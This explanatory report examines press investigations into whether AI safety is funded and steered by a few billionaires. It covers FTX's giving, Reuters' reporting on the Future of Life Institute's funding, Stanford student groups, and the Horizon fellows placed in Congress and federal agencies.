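# Is AI safety a billionaires' project? Press investigations of its funding, and how accurate they are

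## What does it mean to call AI safety a billionaires' project?

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, including harm that could follow if humans lost control of them. Some people in the field test how models behave under attack or study how they work internally. Others draft rules for the companies that build them. Since 2022, many news stories have described the field as the creation of a few rich technology men whose money funds its institutes and gets its views heard in government. That description combines several accusations, and some could be true even if others are false.

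The term "AI safety" is somewhat ambiguous. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, a 2023 guide to the rival camps in AI, says it used to mean practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) distinguishes a broad conception of the field, which covers preventing any harm from AI, from a narrow one, which covers only or mainly preventing catastrophes from future systems. The press stories are about the narrow field, but billionaires provide a smaller share of the funding under the broad conception, which includes a carmaker's crash engineers.

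### The quarrel with AI ethics

AI ethics is research and advocacy on harms such as discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and concentrated corporate power. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety. Injustice and facial recognition came up almost only in the ethics papers, while catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks came up almost only in the safety papers. Papers in both fields raised concerns about opaque models, bad benchmarks and weak governance.

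AI ethics and AI safety researchers came to dispute each other's motives partly because they compete for the same attention and funding. Ethics researchers had spent years documenting harm from products already on sale, and now people backed by technology fortunes were telling the public to fear a machine that did not yet exist. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, argued that a wealthy movement was steering AI research and speeding up the race to build harmful systems. Some on the safety side answered that their critics were in denial about what AI could do. The dispute reached a wider public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a safety nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to pause training their most advanced systems for at least six months. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas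 recount that some of the most deeply felt criticism came from researchers who also worked on AI's risks to society and thought the letter focused on speculation and neglected present harm. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's remark that the two communities "despise each other".

Little of this hostility appears in the research literature. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged, meaning they barely dealt with the other field's positions. They found outright rejection of the other field's framing in 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers, 32 papers in all. A language model sorted the papers, and the two researchers checked by hand every paper it had put in one of the rarer classes and a sample of the rest. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics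 Research* (2025), a network analysis of over 6,000 papers, likewise found strong clustering within each field and fragile links between them. The dispute takes place mostly in the press, on social media and at conferences, where claims about funding spread further than claims about method. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) counts financial interests and rivalry among the causes of the divide but calls it simplistic to blame them alone. One writer on the ethics side, in an essay that OODA Loop reproduced, objected even to the word "schism" as ahistorical.

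### Effective altruism and five donors

The movement in Gebru's title is effective altruism, whose members use evidence and argument to look for the ways of giving and working that do the most good. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Beatrice Nolan and Emily Forlini (2026) trace it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. Members of that group pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities they judge most effective.

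Effective altruism is linked to AI by a concern with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many effective altruists hold that future people count as much as living ones, and that there could be enormously many of them. If 100 billion people will live in the future as long as humanity survives, then an act that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves, on average, 100,000 lives, which few charities can match. This result depends on the one-in-a-million figure, which nobody can measure. Still, a 2022 feature that REDEF reposted describes preventing existential risk as having become a top priority for the movement. According to Gebru, the movement's careers service, 80,000 Hours, ranked technical AI safety research and AI governance as its top two careers.

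Effective altruism and AI safety overlap a good deal, but they have separate memberships. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the belief that all safety researchers share effective altruism's long-term philosophy as one of the oversimplified stories that go uncorrected because the two camps stay silent.

Five donors recur in the press accounts:

- Elon Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, helped to found OpenAI, and later started a competing AI lab, xAI.
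- Dustin Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and then, with his wife Cari Tuna, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.
- Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype and has since put money into both safety groups and AI companies.
- Peter Thiel co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, and was an early investor in Facebook.
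- Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022; a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

The list is a little arbitrary. Gebru's essay names all five, plus the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Ben Delo. The five also have different ties to effective altruism. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) counts Moskovitz among the movement's early players, and New Humanist reports that MacAskill personally persuaded Bankman-Fried, then an undergraduate, to earn a fortune so he could give it away.

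### How reporters trace the money

The most useful document is Form 990-PF, the annual tax return of a US private foundation, a charity that typically gets its money from one person, family or company and gives it out as grants. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-PF* require a foundation to list every grant it paid that year, state each grant's purpose more specifically than "charitable" or "scientific", and let anyone inspect the return. The foundation must also name its major donors.

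The form can come out long after a grant is paid, though. A foundation that keeps calendar-year accounts files by mid-May of the following year and can get an automatic six-month extension, so a grant paid in January 2022 may not become public until November 2023. The form also has a separate list for grants approved but not yet paid, and these grants appear again on the list of paid grants when the money goes out. A reporter who adds up both lists over several years will count some of the money twice.

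Groups that receive the grants disclose much less. According to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*, most tax-exempt organisations need not tell the public who their contributors are. A reporter can therefore trace a foundation's grants to a think tank, but often cannot start with the think tank and find its funders.

Donor-advised funds obscure which donor's money went to which charity. A donor gives money to a sponsoring charity, takes the tax deduction at once, and later advises the sponsor where to send it. The sponsor publishes one combined list of recipients, without matching them to donors. If a foundation gives to such a fund, the foundation's tax return lists only the sponsor, not the charity that eventually receives the money. Flannery and Mittendorf (2025), in *Are Donor-Advised Funds Facilitating Opaque Giving to Politically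 Engaged Charities?*, note that Matthew Whitaker, then acting US attorney general, told a congressional hearing that he did not know who had funded his former nonprofit employer, because the money had come through a donor-advised fund.

They also examined charities' tax returns for 2020 to 2022. Sponsors of these funds gave to politically engaged charities, those that lobby or have ties to campaigning groups, at nearly 1.7 times the rate of other givers. Sponsors that got more of their money from private foundations favored these charities more strongly. This is consistent with some foundations using the funds to hide political gifts, but it cannot show that any particular foundation did so. The study covers American charity in general and has no findings specific to AI.

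Personal gifts and private investments leave even less of a public record. A donor who gives from his own account files no foundation return, and his personal tax return is confidential. If he buys shares in an unlisted AI company, the purchase may appear in a press release or, years later, in a stock-market filing, or it may never become public. Shares owned by his foundation, however, should appear on its balance sheet. These are American rules, and they do not cover a donor who gives directly from Estonia to a British university.

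Some funders publish more than the law requires. Coefficient Giving promises in *Our Process for Publishing Grants* to publish the "vast majority" of its grants, usually within a few months. It leaves out rare cases where publicity could endanger grantees or make their work much less effective, especially in sensitive political or legal settings, and it sometimes groups similar grants in one entry. EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, lists the recipient, project and amount for its "public grants", which may not be all of its grants. These databases are therefore better evidence that a grant was made than that one wasn't, and the gaps may well fall on political work, which investigative reporters would most like to examine.

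Court filings can reveal far more about private dealings, but they exist only where somebody sued or went bankrupt. After FTX failed, the people running its bankruptcy tried to recover donations, and such claims name the recipient, the date and the amount. Lawsuits between former partners make private emails public. But the party that files chooses what to include, and a settlement can end the case before a court tests any of it.

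A foundation could pay for most of a group's work in Washington without the U.S. lobbying register connecting the two. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), an outside organisation that puts more than $5,000 a quarter into someone else's lobbying counts as an affiliate only if it also helps to plan, supervise or control that lobbying. The guidance classes merely donating as a passive role. It also exempts an organisation with its own lobbyists from registering if it spends no more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. A person counts as a lobbyist only after more than one contact with a covered official, and only if lobbying takes up at least 20% of the time he or she spends working for that client over three months.

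### Four claims in one story

Suppose three geologists begin to study floods from glacial lakes in 1990, on ordinary university salaries. In 2015 a rich mountaineer hears one of them lecture and opens an institute. By 2020 she pays 45 of the 50 people in the world who work on the subject. The field was 25 years old when she found it, but nine tenths of its jobs would now be at risk if she lost interest. From the same tax returns, a careless reporter could produce either an accurate headline saying that she bankrolls flood science or a false one saying that she invented the flood scare.

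People who call AI safety a billionaires' project claim that billionaires started the field (origin) and that it depends on their money (dependence). They usually add that the money sets the field's views (direction) and that the donors stand to gain (motive).

Whether billionaires created AI safety is mostly a question of dates, though the answer depends heavily on what "created" means. The claim is stronger if the first organisations opened with the donors' money, or if hardly anyone worked on the problem until they funded it. Papers, meetings and paid posts from before the donors arrived count against it. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces AI safety and AI ethics to older work in technology ethics and safety engineering, but dates their emergence as formal fields only from the mid-2010s. The claim may therefore be harder to defend if AI safety is dated from its ideas rather than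 from when people were employed to work on it.

Measuring the field's dependence on these donors means calculating their share of everything it spends. A high share supports the claim, and so do layoffs when a donor quits. Large sums from governments, universities or small givers would count against it, as would a quick recovery after a big funder disappeared. Total spending is the hardest part to calculate, because AI companies employ safety researchers themselves and it isn't obvious whether to include those salaries. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. This is strong evidence about Redwood but weak evidence about the other places where safety researchers work.

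Direction is the hardest of the four to test, because a donor can shape a field without changing anyone's mind. If he funds only people who already agree with him, they get salaries and press officers while those who disagree find other jobs, and the field moves toward his views. Agreement between grantees and funders is therefore not enough to show direction. Better evidence would be researchers who changed their views after the money came, grants with conditions on what the work may conclude, or critics who lost funding for their criticism. Evidence against direction would be researchers who held their views before they were funded, and grantees who contradict their funders in public and keep the grant.

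Press accounts often show that a donor could profit from AI safety, but not that he gave for that reason. A donor who owns shares in an AI company could gain from a rule that burdens its rivals. Judging whether that was his motive requires other evidence, such as private messages, the timing of his gifts, and above all what he supports when it goes against his interests. When Musk backed the six-month pause, some people suspected that he wanted time for his own planned lab to catch up, as ITPro Today reported. The suspicion was reasonable, but someone sincerely worried about AI might also plan to start a lab. A donor who had no stake in AI, or who pressed for rules that cut the value of his own holdings, would be evidence against a profit motive.

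The financial ties may also have the opposite effect and encourage going easy on the industry. Williams (2026), who wants AI development restrained, makes that complaint in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how badly a crash in AI company values would hurt safety funding, and suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, like the AI company employees who now give, have a lot of their wealth tied to AI. If Chen is right, a rule that slowed the industry would cost these donors money. That would weaken the version of the motive claim in which they promote fear of AI to get rich, and strengthen the version in which they will never push the companies very hard.

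## What did the press report as FTX rose and fell?

The first magazine profiles of the people spending this money were friendly. In August 2022, three months before FTX collapsed, Time put effective altruism on its cover with *Want to Do More Good?* (Bajekal, 2022), a profile of William MacAskill published shortly before his book on what we owe to future generations. Bajekal was frank about who paid for the movement. She reported that foundations aligned with it had given away more than $600 million in publicly listed grants in 2021, about four times as much as five years earlier. The vast majority of the movement's new wealth came from Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, who were together worth more than $26 billion.

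This is the dependence claim, made in passing in a sympathetic article, but it is about effective altruism as a whole, and AI safety got only part of the money. Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's grantmaker, gave away more than $440 million in 2021. A third went to global health and development, and 28%, roughly $123 million, went to everything aimed at the long-term future, including biosecurity and the growth of the movement. Bajekal also wrote that MacAskill counted on billionaires' generosity and worried about depending on it. The movement had started much smaller, and the first significant donations to MacAskill's Centre for Effective Altruism came from a Boston social worker and her husband.

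Bajekal told her readers that she had signed the Giving What We Can pledge and gave away about 15% of her pretax income, mostly to charities that effective altruists recommend. A critic could fairly call her an insider, though her money went to global health, climate and animal welfare, and she had never met the movement's leaders before she began reporting.

Lewis-Kraus (2022) profiled MacAskill for The New Yorker the same month in *The reluctant prophet of effective altruism*. The subtitle was a question about whether his followers, who now worried about runaway AI, had "lost their way". Effective altruists were still pleased with the coverage. When TW123 (2022) shared the Time piece on a forum for the movement, in *Cover story on EA in Time magazine*, one reader praised a run of "nuanced, high-quality coverage" and another credited MacAskill's publicists. The philosopher Alice Crary (2023),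 who is hostile to the movement, also remembered a "blitz of largely positive media attention".

Some reporters turned critical before the crash. In October 2022, MIT Technology Review described donors pouring millions into political committees and the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grantmaking fund, to fight what it called "theoretical menaces ripped from the pages of science fiction".

### A congressional race in Oregon

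Reporters in Oregon had been asking about Bankman-Fried's money since February. Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate, was seeking the Democratic nomination in the state's new 6th Congressional District. His main backer was Protect Our Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates). Bankman-Fried supplied much of its money, and a rival's campaign manager accused him of trying to buy a seat for a friend. Flynn's manager, Avital Balwit, replied in Willamette Week's *Cryptocurrency Billionaire’s Political Action Committee Spends Early and Big* (2022) that Flynn and Bankman-Fried had never met or talked.

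By late April the super PAC had spent more than $7 million on Flynn. No other congressional candidate in the country had attracted even half as much outside spending, according to VanderHart (2022), in *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon’s new congressional district?*, a report for Oregon Public Broadcasting. VanderHart used campaign filings, LinkedIn pages, a forum post and interviews to work out how the two men might be connected:

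- Flynn's wife worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2017 and 2018, and Bankman-Fried had a short job there in the same period.
- Andrew Snyder-Beattie, once Flynn's boss at Oxford, now made biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy. He had urged effective altruists to give Flynn the legal maximum.
- The super PAC's president also worked for Guarding Against Pandemics, a campaign group that Bankman-Fried's brother Gabe ran and that Bankman-Fried helped to fund.

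VanderHart thought pandemic prevention was the more likely reason for the super PAC's support of Flynn, and the evidence favours that. AI safety was also a possible motive, since Flynn had spent years at the Centre for the Governance of AI. But he had studied pandemics since 2015 and had helped write a prevention plan that ended up in a White House proposal. He said he was running largely because Congress had dropped it. The super PAC also spent nearly $3 million on two other Democrats whom Guarding Against Pandemics had endorsed, though this is weaker evidence than it looks because Bankman-Fried's money was behind both groups.

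The other theory was that Bankman-Fried wanted allies in Congress who would favor light regulation of cryptocurrency. Balwit told Salon (2022) that the super PAC had picked Flynn for his work on pandemic prevention, and Flynn said he had no interest in crypto. VanderHart tried to reach Bankman-Fried through his brother and through FTX, but never got an explanation of the spending from him. Flynn admitted that he was only guessing at Bankman-Fried's reasons.

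The story grew in April, when the House Majority PAC, a super PAC close to then-Speaker Nancy Pelosi, bought about $1 million of ads for Flynn. The PAC rarely takes sides in primaries. Six of Flynn's opponents jointly condemned the move, and some people suspected that the party had traded its support for a share of Bankman-Fried's fortune. VanderHart found no such deal in the campaign finance filings. A spokesperson for the PAC told HuffPost that it supported Flynn to help secure a Democratic majority.

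Flynn lost to Andrea Salinas, a state representative, who led him 41% to 19% in the early returns reported in Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022). Two weeks later, the paper's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn* (2022) revealed that Protect Our Future was the donor behind another super PAC, Justice Unites Us. That PAC said it existed to support Asian Americans in politics, but it had spent $846,000 on Flynn, who is white, and nothing on any other candidate. It reported the spending in April but did not have to name its donor until after the May primary. Protect Our Future had spent $11.4 million on the race under its own name, a record for one PAC backing one candidate in a House primary.

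The Oregon reporters showed that Bankman-Fried spent large sums on politics, sometimes through a second committee that hid the source until voting had ended. They found nothing to suggest that he was buying influence over AI policy.

### What FTX had put into AI

After FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, reporters began to ask what would happen to the researchers it had been paying. In *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*, a Fortune newsletter that mixes reporting with his own opinions, Kahn (2022) claimed that AI safety itself depended on this funding. FTX's Future Fund had pledged $160 million to various causes, many of them AI safety projects, and had talked of giving as much as $1 billion a year. Its directors and advisers had all just resigned, saying that they did not expect it to honour most of its grants. Kahn feared that the field would lose money, and that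 it would also lose students if effective altruism fell into disgrace.

The scandal also left the movement with only one of the two very large donors Time had counted. Fortune (2022) noted that Open Philanthropy was already funding work on many of the same problems. Some grantees therefore had another place to apply, but Moskovitz's choices now mattered more.

The New York Times reported a much larger figure for FTX's funding. Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations, according to *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a summary of the newspaper's findings published that December by the education company DeepLearning.AI. People at some of these organisations told the Times anonymously that they feared having to return the money in the bankruptcy.

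Of the $530 million total, $500 million went to a single company, Anthropic. Kahn describes that deal as venture capital. Bankman-Fried led a $580 million investment round in the company, which was building powerful models as well as studying how to make them safe. Unlike a donor, an investor gets shares he can sell. Without Anthropic, about $30 million remains for roughly 70 organisations, an average of a little over $400,000 each. Cornell University got $1.5 million and the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit, got $1.25 million. Losing grants of this size can close a small group, but counting the full $530 million as charity for AI safety would overstate FTX's giving to the field more than fifteenfold.

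Bankman-Fried had said that effective altruism motivated his giving, so some people wondered whether it had also helped him excuse fraud. MacAskill answered on Twitter that anyone who had deceived customers had "entirely abandoned the principles" of the movement.

### Gebru's essay in Wired

Timnit Gebru's opinion essay in Wired appeared later the same month. She had a side in the quarrel, having co-led Google's Ethical AI team. She was less concerned with who would lose their grants than with what the grants had already done. She argued that a rich movement had steered AI research and set off a race to build harmful systems, which is a strong form of the direction claim.

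Some of it fits what Kahn reported. Musk co-founded OpenAI partly out of fear of what advanced AI might do, and Bankman-Fried's largest AI investment was in Anthropic. So rich men who worried about AI helped start or expand two of the companies now competing to build it, which counts against the view that their money only slows AI development.

It is harder to show that their money caused the race. Google already owned DeepMind and had ordinary commercial reasons to build better models. We would need to know how fast Google and the others would have moved without OpenAI and Anthropic, and we can't learn that from a list of donors. The claim about OpenAI and Anthropic is also separate from the one about nonprofits and universities, because a donor could speed up the companies without changing what any academic believed, or the reverse.

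### The Musk Foundation and the pause letter

In March 2023 the press turned to Elon Musk, who had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking AI labs to pause, and looked into who funded the institute. *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* (Hendrix, 2023) described it as "funded and advised by Elon Musk", a description that didn't say how much he had given. Reuters was more specific and was criticized for it.

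The agency's first story, *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing ‘risks to society’*, by Narayan, Hu and colleagues, reported that the institute's money came primarily from the Musk Foundation, along with the London group Founders Pledge and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Its source was the European Union's transparency register, in which groups that lobby the EU declare their funding. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation is a large sponsor of donor-advised funds, so readers can learn little from its name about who chose to give.

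Two days later, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023) called the institute "primarily funded by the Musk Foundation" and left out the other two funders. By 5 April Reuters had corrected this second story to call the foundation "a major, not the primary donor", but the headline kept the words "Musk-backed campaign". The Malaysian paper The Star still has a copy of the second story with the old wording, and the Indian site ThePrint has a copy of the first story that still includes the claim about primary funding.

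The correction did not name the primary donor. On its *Finances* page, the Future of Life Institute says that Musk paid for its first grant programme soon after it opened in 2014, but that its largest donor "by far" is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who made a large unconditional gift in 2021. The institute has relied on that kind of money since. In 2024 it spent about $17 million, took in $85,000 from individual and new donors, and covered the gap from its endowment. Reuters had therefore named the wrong billionaire, though the institute did depend heavily on one very rich, if less famous, man. A register entry that covers a single year could also list Musk first even if Buterin had given far more overall.

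The second Reuters story rested mainly on interviews with researchers whose work the letter cited. Margaret Mitchell, who used to oversee ethical AI research at Google, said the letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) promoted "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI". That comes close to claiming both direction and motive. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told the reporter that it was "quite hilarious" to think Musk was trying to slow down his competitors, and that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. Musk did not respond to requests for comment. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said that its staff wrote the text after consulting experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and that the other signatories saw it only when asked to sign. It also said that discrimination, misinformation and other present harms deserved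 attention.

These replies come from an interested party, though nobody in the Reuters stories contradicted them. They cover only Musk's role in one letter, not any influence he had when he helped the institute get started.

The Reuters reporters did not mention a better example of donor influence at the Future of Life Institute, which was Jaan Tallinn's seat on its board. He has held the seat since the institute was founded, and its finance page once named him as the exception to its rule that donors have no influence on its positions. In newer wording, the institute says that he has given it money in the past, that he shares decisions with four other directors, and that its rules on conflicts of interest bind all five equally. One vote in five gives him a formal say in policy, though not control, and nobody has shown that Musk had such a say.

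### Student groups at Stanford and elsewhere

In July 2023, the Washington Post published a news report on universities by Nitasha Tiku, which also ran in the Anchorage Daily News as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). Tiku drew on interviews with students, professors, critics and an Open Philanthropy spokesperson, and on grants, emails and blog posts. She wrote that Musk, Bankman-Fried, Tallinn, Buterin and Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy had worked to move "doomsayers from the tech industry's margins into the mainstream". In this account, the donors made existing doomsayers respectable, which counts against the idea that the donors invented the worry.

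The largest figure Tiku reported was the "nearly half a billion dollars" that Open Philanthropy had put into a pipeline of people to fight rogue AI. She wrote that the money had funded work including think tanks, research, YouTube channels and scholarships. She also described AI safety clubs on about 20 campuses and a fellowship that could pay a student leader up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for the group's expenses.

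An Open Philanthropy employee replied in a comment on Lizka's *Washington Post article about EA university groups* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The employee wrote that the half billion was a fair figure for eight years of spending on AI, counting some broader work on effective altruism and existential risk, but that less than 5% of it, or under $25 million, had gone to student activities. The employee said the $80,000 was a full-time rate for someone taking a year off to organise in an expensive city, and most organisers got far less. One typical group spent about $2,800 on food, $1,500 on books, $200 on software and $3,000 on a retreat, or $7,500 in all.

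The Post's numbers were right, but a quick reader could wrongly conclude that students were sharing half a billion dollars. The employee did not ask for a correction and thanked Tiku for checking several points before publication. Other forum users disagreed about the tone. One called the article "within tolerance", while another objected to words such as "enthralled" and to the way Tiku treated Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive. Karnofsky had written in 2016 that working on AI risk brought little money or status. Tiku pointed out that his wife and brother-in-law had co-founded Anthropic, but they did so years later. The family tie was a conflict of interest by 2023, but it is poor evidence of why the foundation took up AI risk.

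Tiku's best evidence on direction came from Gabriel Mukobi, the student who started Stanford's AI alignment group. He announced in a blog post that the group would recruit students and "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". A group that chooses its audience this way will end up with members who agree with it, whether or not its argument is sound. Mukobi himself had at first found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity. By Tiku's account, Stanford's effective altruism club and the speed of AI progress changed his mind, and she mentions no grant to him. Still, donors pay for much of the free reading, workshops and seminars that introduce students to the idea, and those could shape opinion even if no donor attached conditions to the money.

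Open Philanthropy gave the two Stanford professors in the story, Paul Edwards and Steve Luby, more than $1.5 million to start a programme on existential risk, but they differed on the danger from AI. Luby came to take it more seriously. Edwards told a national newspaper that a machine takeover was "not happening" for 20 or 30 years, and that climate change was the bigger threat.

Tiku also quoted Gebru, who said that "the conversation is just hijacked" and that talk of future catastrophe drowned out demands to fix present harms. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that algorithmic racism deserved a strong response, and that both it and the more extreme dangers came from AI systems that do not behave as their makers intended. In the forum comment, his colleague compared the two to storms and rising seas, which climate campaigners treat as parts of one problem. This answers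 the charge that the two concerns conflict in principle, but the complaint from AI ethics was largely about who gets limited attention and grant money.

### Where the five names come from

Kahn's newsletter of 15 November 2022 had already named four of the five: Musk, Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried. Gebru's essay is the earliest of these stories to add Thiel, though a blog or forum thread may have listed all five before she did.

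| Story | Kind | Which of the five | Main claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bajekal, August 2022 | Profile | Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried; Musk only as an admirer of MacAskill's book | Dependence |
| Kahn, November 2022 | Newsletter, part opinion | Musk, Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried | Dependence |
| New York Times, as summarised in *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* | Reporting | Bankman-Fried | Dependence |
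| Gebru, November 2022 | Opinion | All five | Direction |
| Reuters, March 2023 | Reporting, later corrected | Musk | Dependence; direction and motive in critics' quotes |
| Washington Post, in the Anchorage Daily News | Reporting | Musk, Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried | Direction |

Kahn and Tiku each wrote about several donors, but neither included Thiel. Tiku did include Buterin, who has a good claim to be on the list because of what his gift did for the Future of Life Institute. Later versions of the list often leave him out.

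## What did reporters find about funded fellows in Congress and agencies?

In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Funded fellows work in a legislator's office or an agency while an outside organisation pays their salaries. Within days, Lazzaro (2023) summarised Bordelon's findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*.

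Some of these fellows worked for the people writing the rules for AI. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was running Congress's inquiry into how to regulate AI, and his main allies on the subject were Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each of those three senators had an Open Philanthropy-funded fellow who worked on AI or a closely related subject. So did Richard Blumenthal, an influential member of the Judiciary Committee, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, and the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. In all, at least nine fellows worked inside government. The total of more than a dozen also includes people at think tanks, who can advise Congress but hold no public post.

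The main link between the donor and the fellows was the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit then about a year old. Most of its fellows specialised in AI or biotechnology, and one worked on space, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* Open Philanthropy was Horizon's first funder. The starting grant was $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, published about two years later.

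Bordelon wrote that the fellows had close ties to a network pushing Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks. Critics feared that this would draw Congress away from rules that would bind tech companies sooner, and many of his sources called the arrangement a conflict of interest. The New American's *Big money AI tech network has tentacles throughout Washington* quotes the AI researcher Deborah Raji as saying that the focus on long-term risks would lead to "fundamentally inappropriate" policies. She wanted lawmakers to deal with privacy, misinformation and copyright, and she suspected Open Philanthropy of favouring licences for advanced AI because they would protect big companies in its network.

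This is the direction claim applied to Congress. A donor may be able to pay for the person who explains the subject to the lawmakers voting on a bill.

Horizon rejected the charge, telling the Washington Examiner, "We do not take or advance particular policy positions." It said its fellows and donors spanned the ideological spectrum, and that the fellows' work was "entirely driven by their host organization". It also says it does not screen applicants for their views. The Examiner's own count gives Horizon some support, since nine fellows had gone to Republican congressional offices and six to Democratic ones. The conservative Heritage Foundation had also recruited from the programme. But worry about AI isn't a party position, so the split doesn't show whether the fellows shared a view on AI risk.

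### How a Horizon placement works

Horizon described the process in its call for 2027 fellows, which Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces:

1. Applicants answer written questions, sit interviews, supply references and take a short paid work test. They need to know a technology well, but they don't need experience in policy.
2. From January to March the new fellows train part-time and online, usually while keeping their old jobs. They learn how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. The training ends with a weekend in Washington, where they meet dozens of people who work on technology policy.
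3. In April and May they look for a host. Fellows decide which offices to approach, while Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. Most get several offers, and nearly all find a place.
4. They start work, usually in the summer. Horizon pays the salary and the host directs and supervises the work. A standard placement lasts 12 months, and some fellows stay for a second term.

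Ordinary fellows earn $130,000 a year, and senior fellows earn $190,000 or more. Junior fellows earn $78,000 and may work only at think tanks. All fellows also get $17,000 in place of benefits. A congressional office gains a full-time specialist without paying the salary, which largely explains why so many offices accept fellows.

Horizon has most of its power before the fellow's first day, when it decides who gets in, what they learn and, to some extent, whom they meet. In the previous year's call, which Opportunity Desk reposted, Horizon said it "connects" fellows with possible hosts. The 2027 call puts more weight on the fellow's own choice, though only the wording may have changed.

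Fellows work for a senator or agency head, who can ignore any memo they write. But this check on their influence is limited. Offices take fellows because nobody on the staff knows the subject well, so the senator or agency head may struggle to notice what a memo has left out.

### Rules for staff on someone else's payroll

Lazzaro and the Washington Examiner both wrote that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows in Congress as well as in the executive branch. They appear to be wrong about Congress. The Act allows a "Federal agency" to borrow staff, and the definition in GovInfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* covers executive agencies, military departments, the courts and bodies such as the Library of Congress. It does not list the offices of senators or representatives. The government's personnel office can add "similar agencies" of the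 legislative branch, but a senator's staff is unlikely to qualify. The House and the Senate have their own ethics rules for fellows, with different limits, so the mistake matters when judging whether a fellow broke a rule.

An agency must first certify that the nonprofit is eligible. Under eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), this means that one of the nonprofit's main functions is to offer advice, research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. The parties then sign a written agreement. The loan can last two years, with up to two more if everyone agrees, and either organisation can end it at any time.

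The agency and the nonprofit negotiate who pays. Under *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the Office of Personnel Management's guidance on these loans, the side that benefits more should normally pay more of the cost, though exceptions are possible when one side can't afford its share. By that standard, a nonprofit that pays the whole salary should be getting most of the benefit, which seems inconsistent with Horizon's description of the programme as a service to government.

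Two other parts of the guidance fit poorly with a programme like Horizon's. Borrowed employees must already have spent at least 90 days in a career position with the lender. Agencies also should not use these loans to help people change careers, or offer permanent jobs to the people they borrow. Horizon advertises its fellowship as the start of a career in public service, and by its own figures, over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy and government roles. A fellow could still take a job at another agency or in Congress without an offer from the host, but a scheme for lending staff is an odd way to recruit them.

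Borrowed staff also come under federal conflict-of-interest law. They may not take part in a matter in which they, their close family or the organisation they are connected with has a financial interest. Because the interest must be financial, a nonprofit that cares a great deal about AI policy but earns nothing from it would probably not trigger the ban.

Congress instead asks that the fellowship be educational. The House Ethics Committee lets an office accept a fellow from a mid-career education programme while the fellow's employer keeps paying them. Someone unconnected with the office should run the programme and be willing to confirm the sponsorship in writing. Members may not raise money for programmes that place fellows in their own offices. In the Senate, a fellowship must mainly benefit the fellow's education, rather than mainly help the office do its official work. The supervising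 senator decides whether a fellowship meets that test, according to the Senate Ethics Committee (2021), and also receives the fellow's free help.

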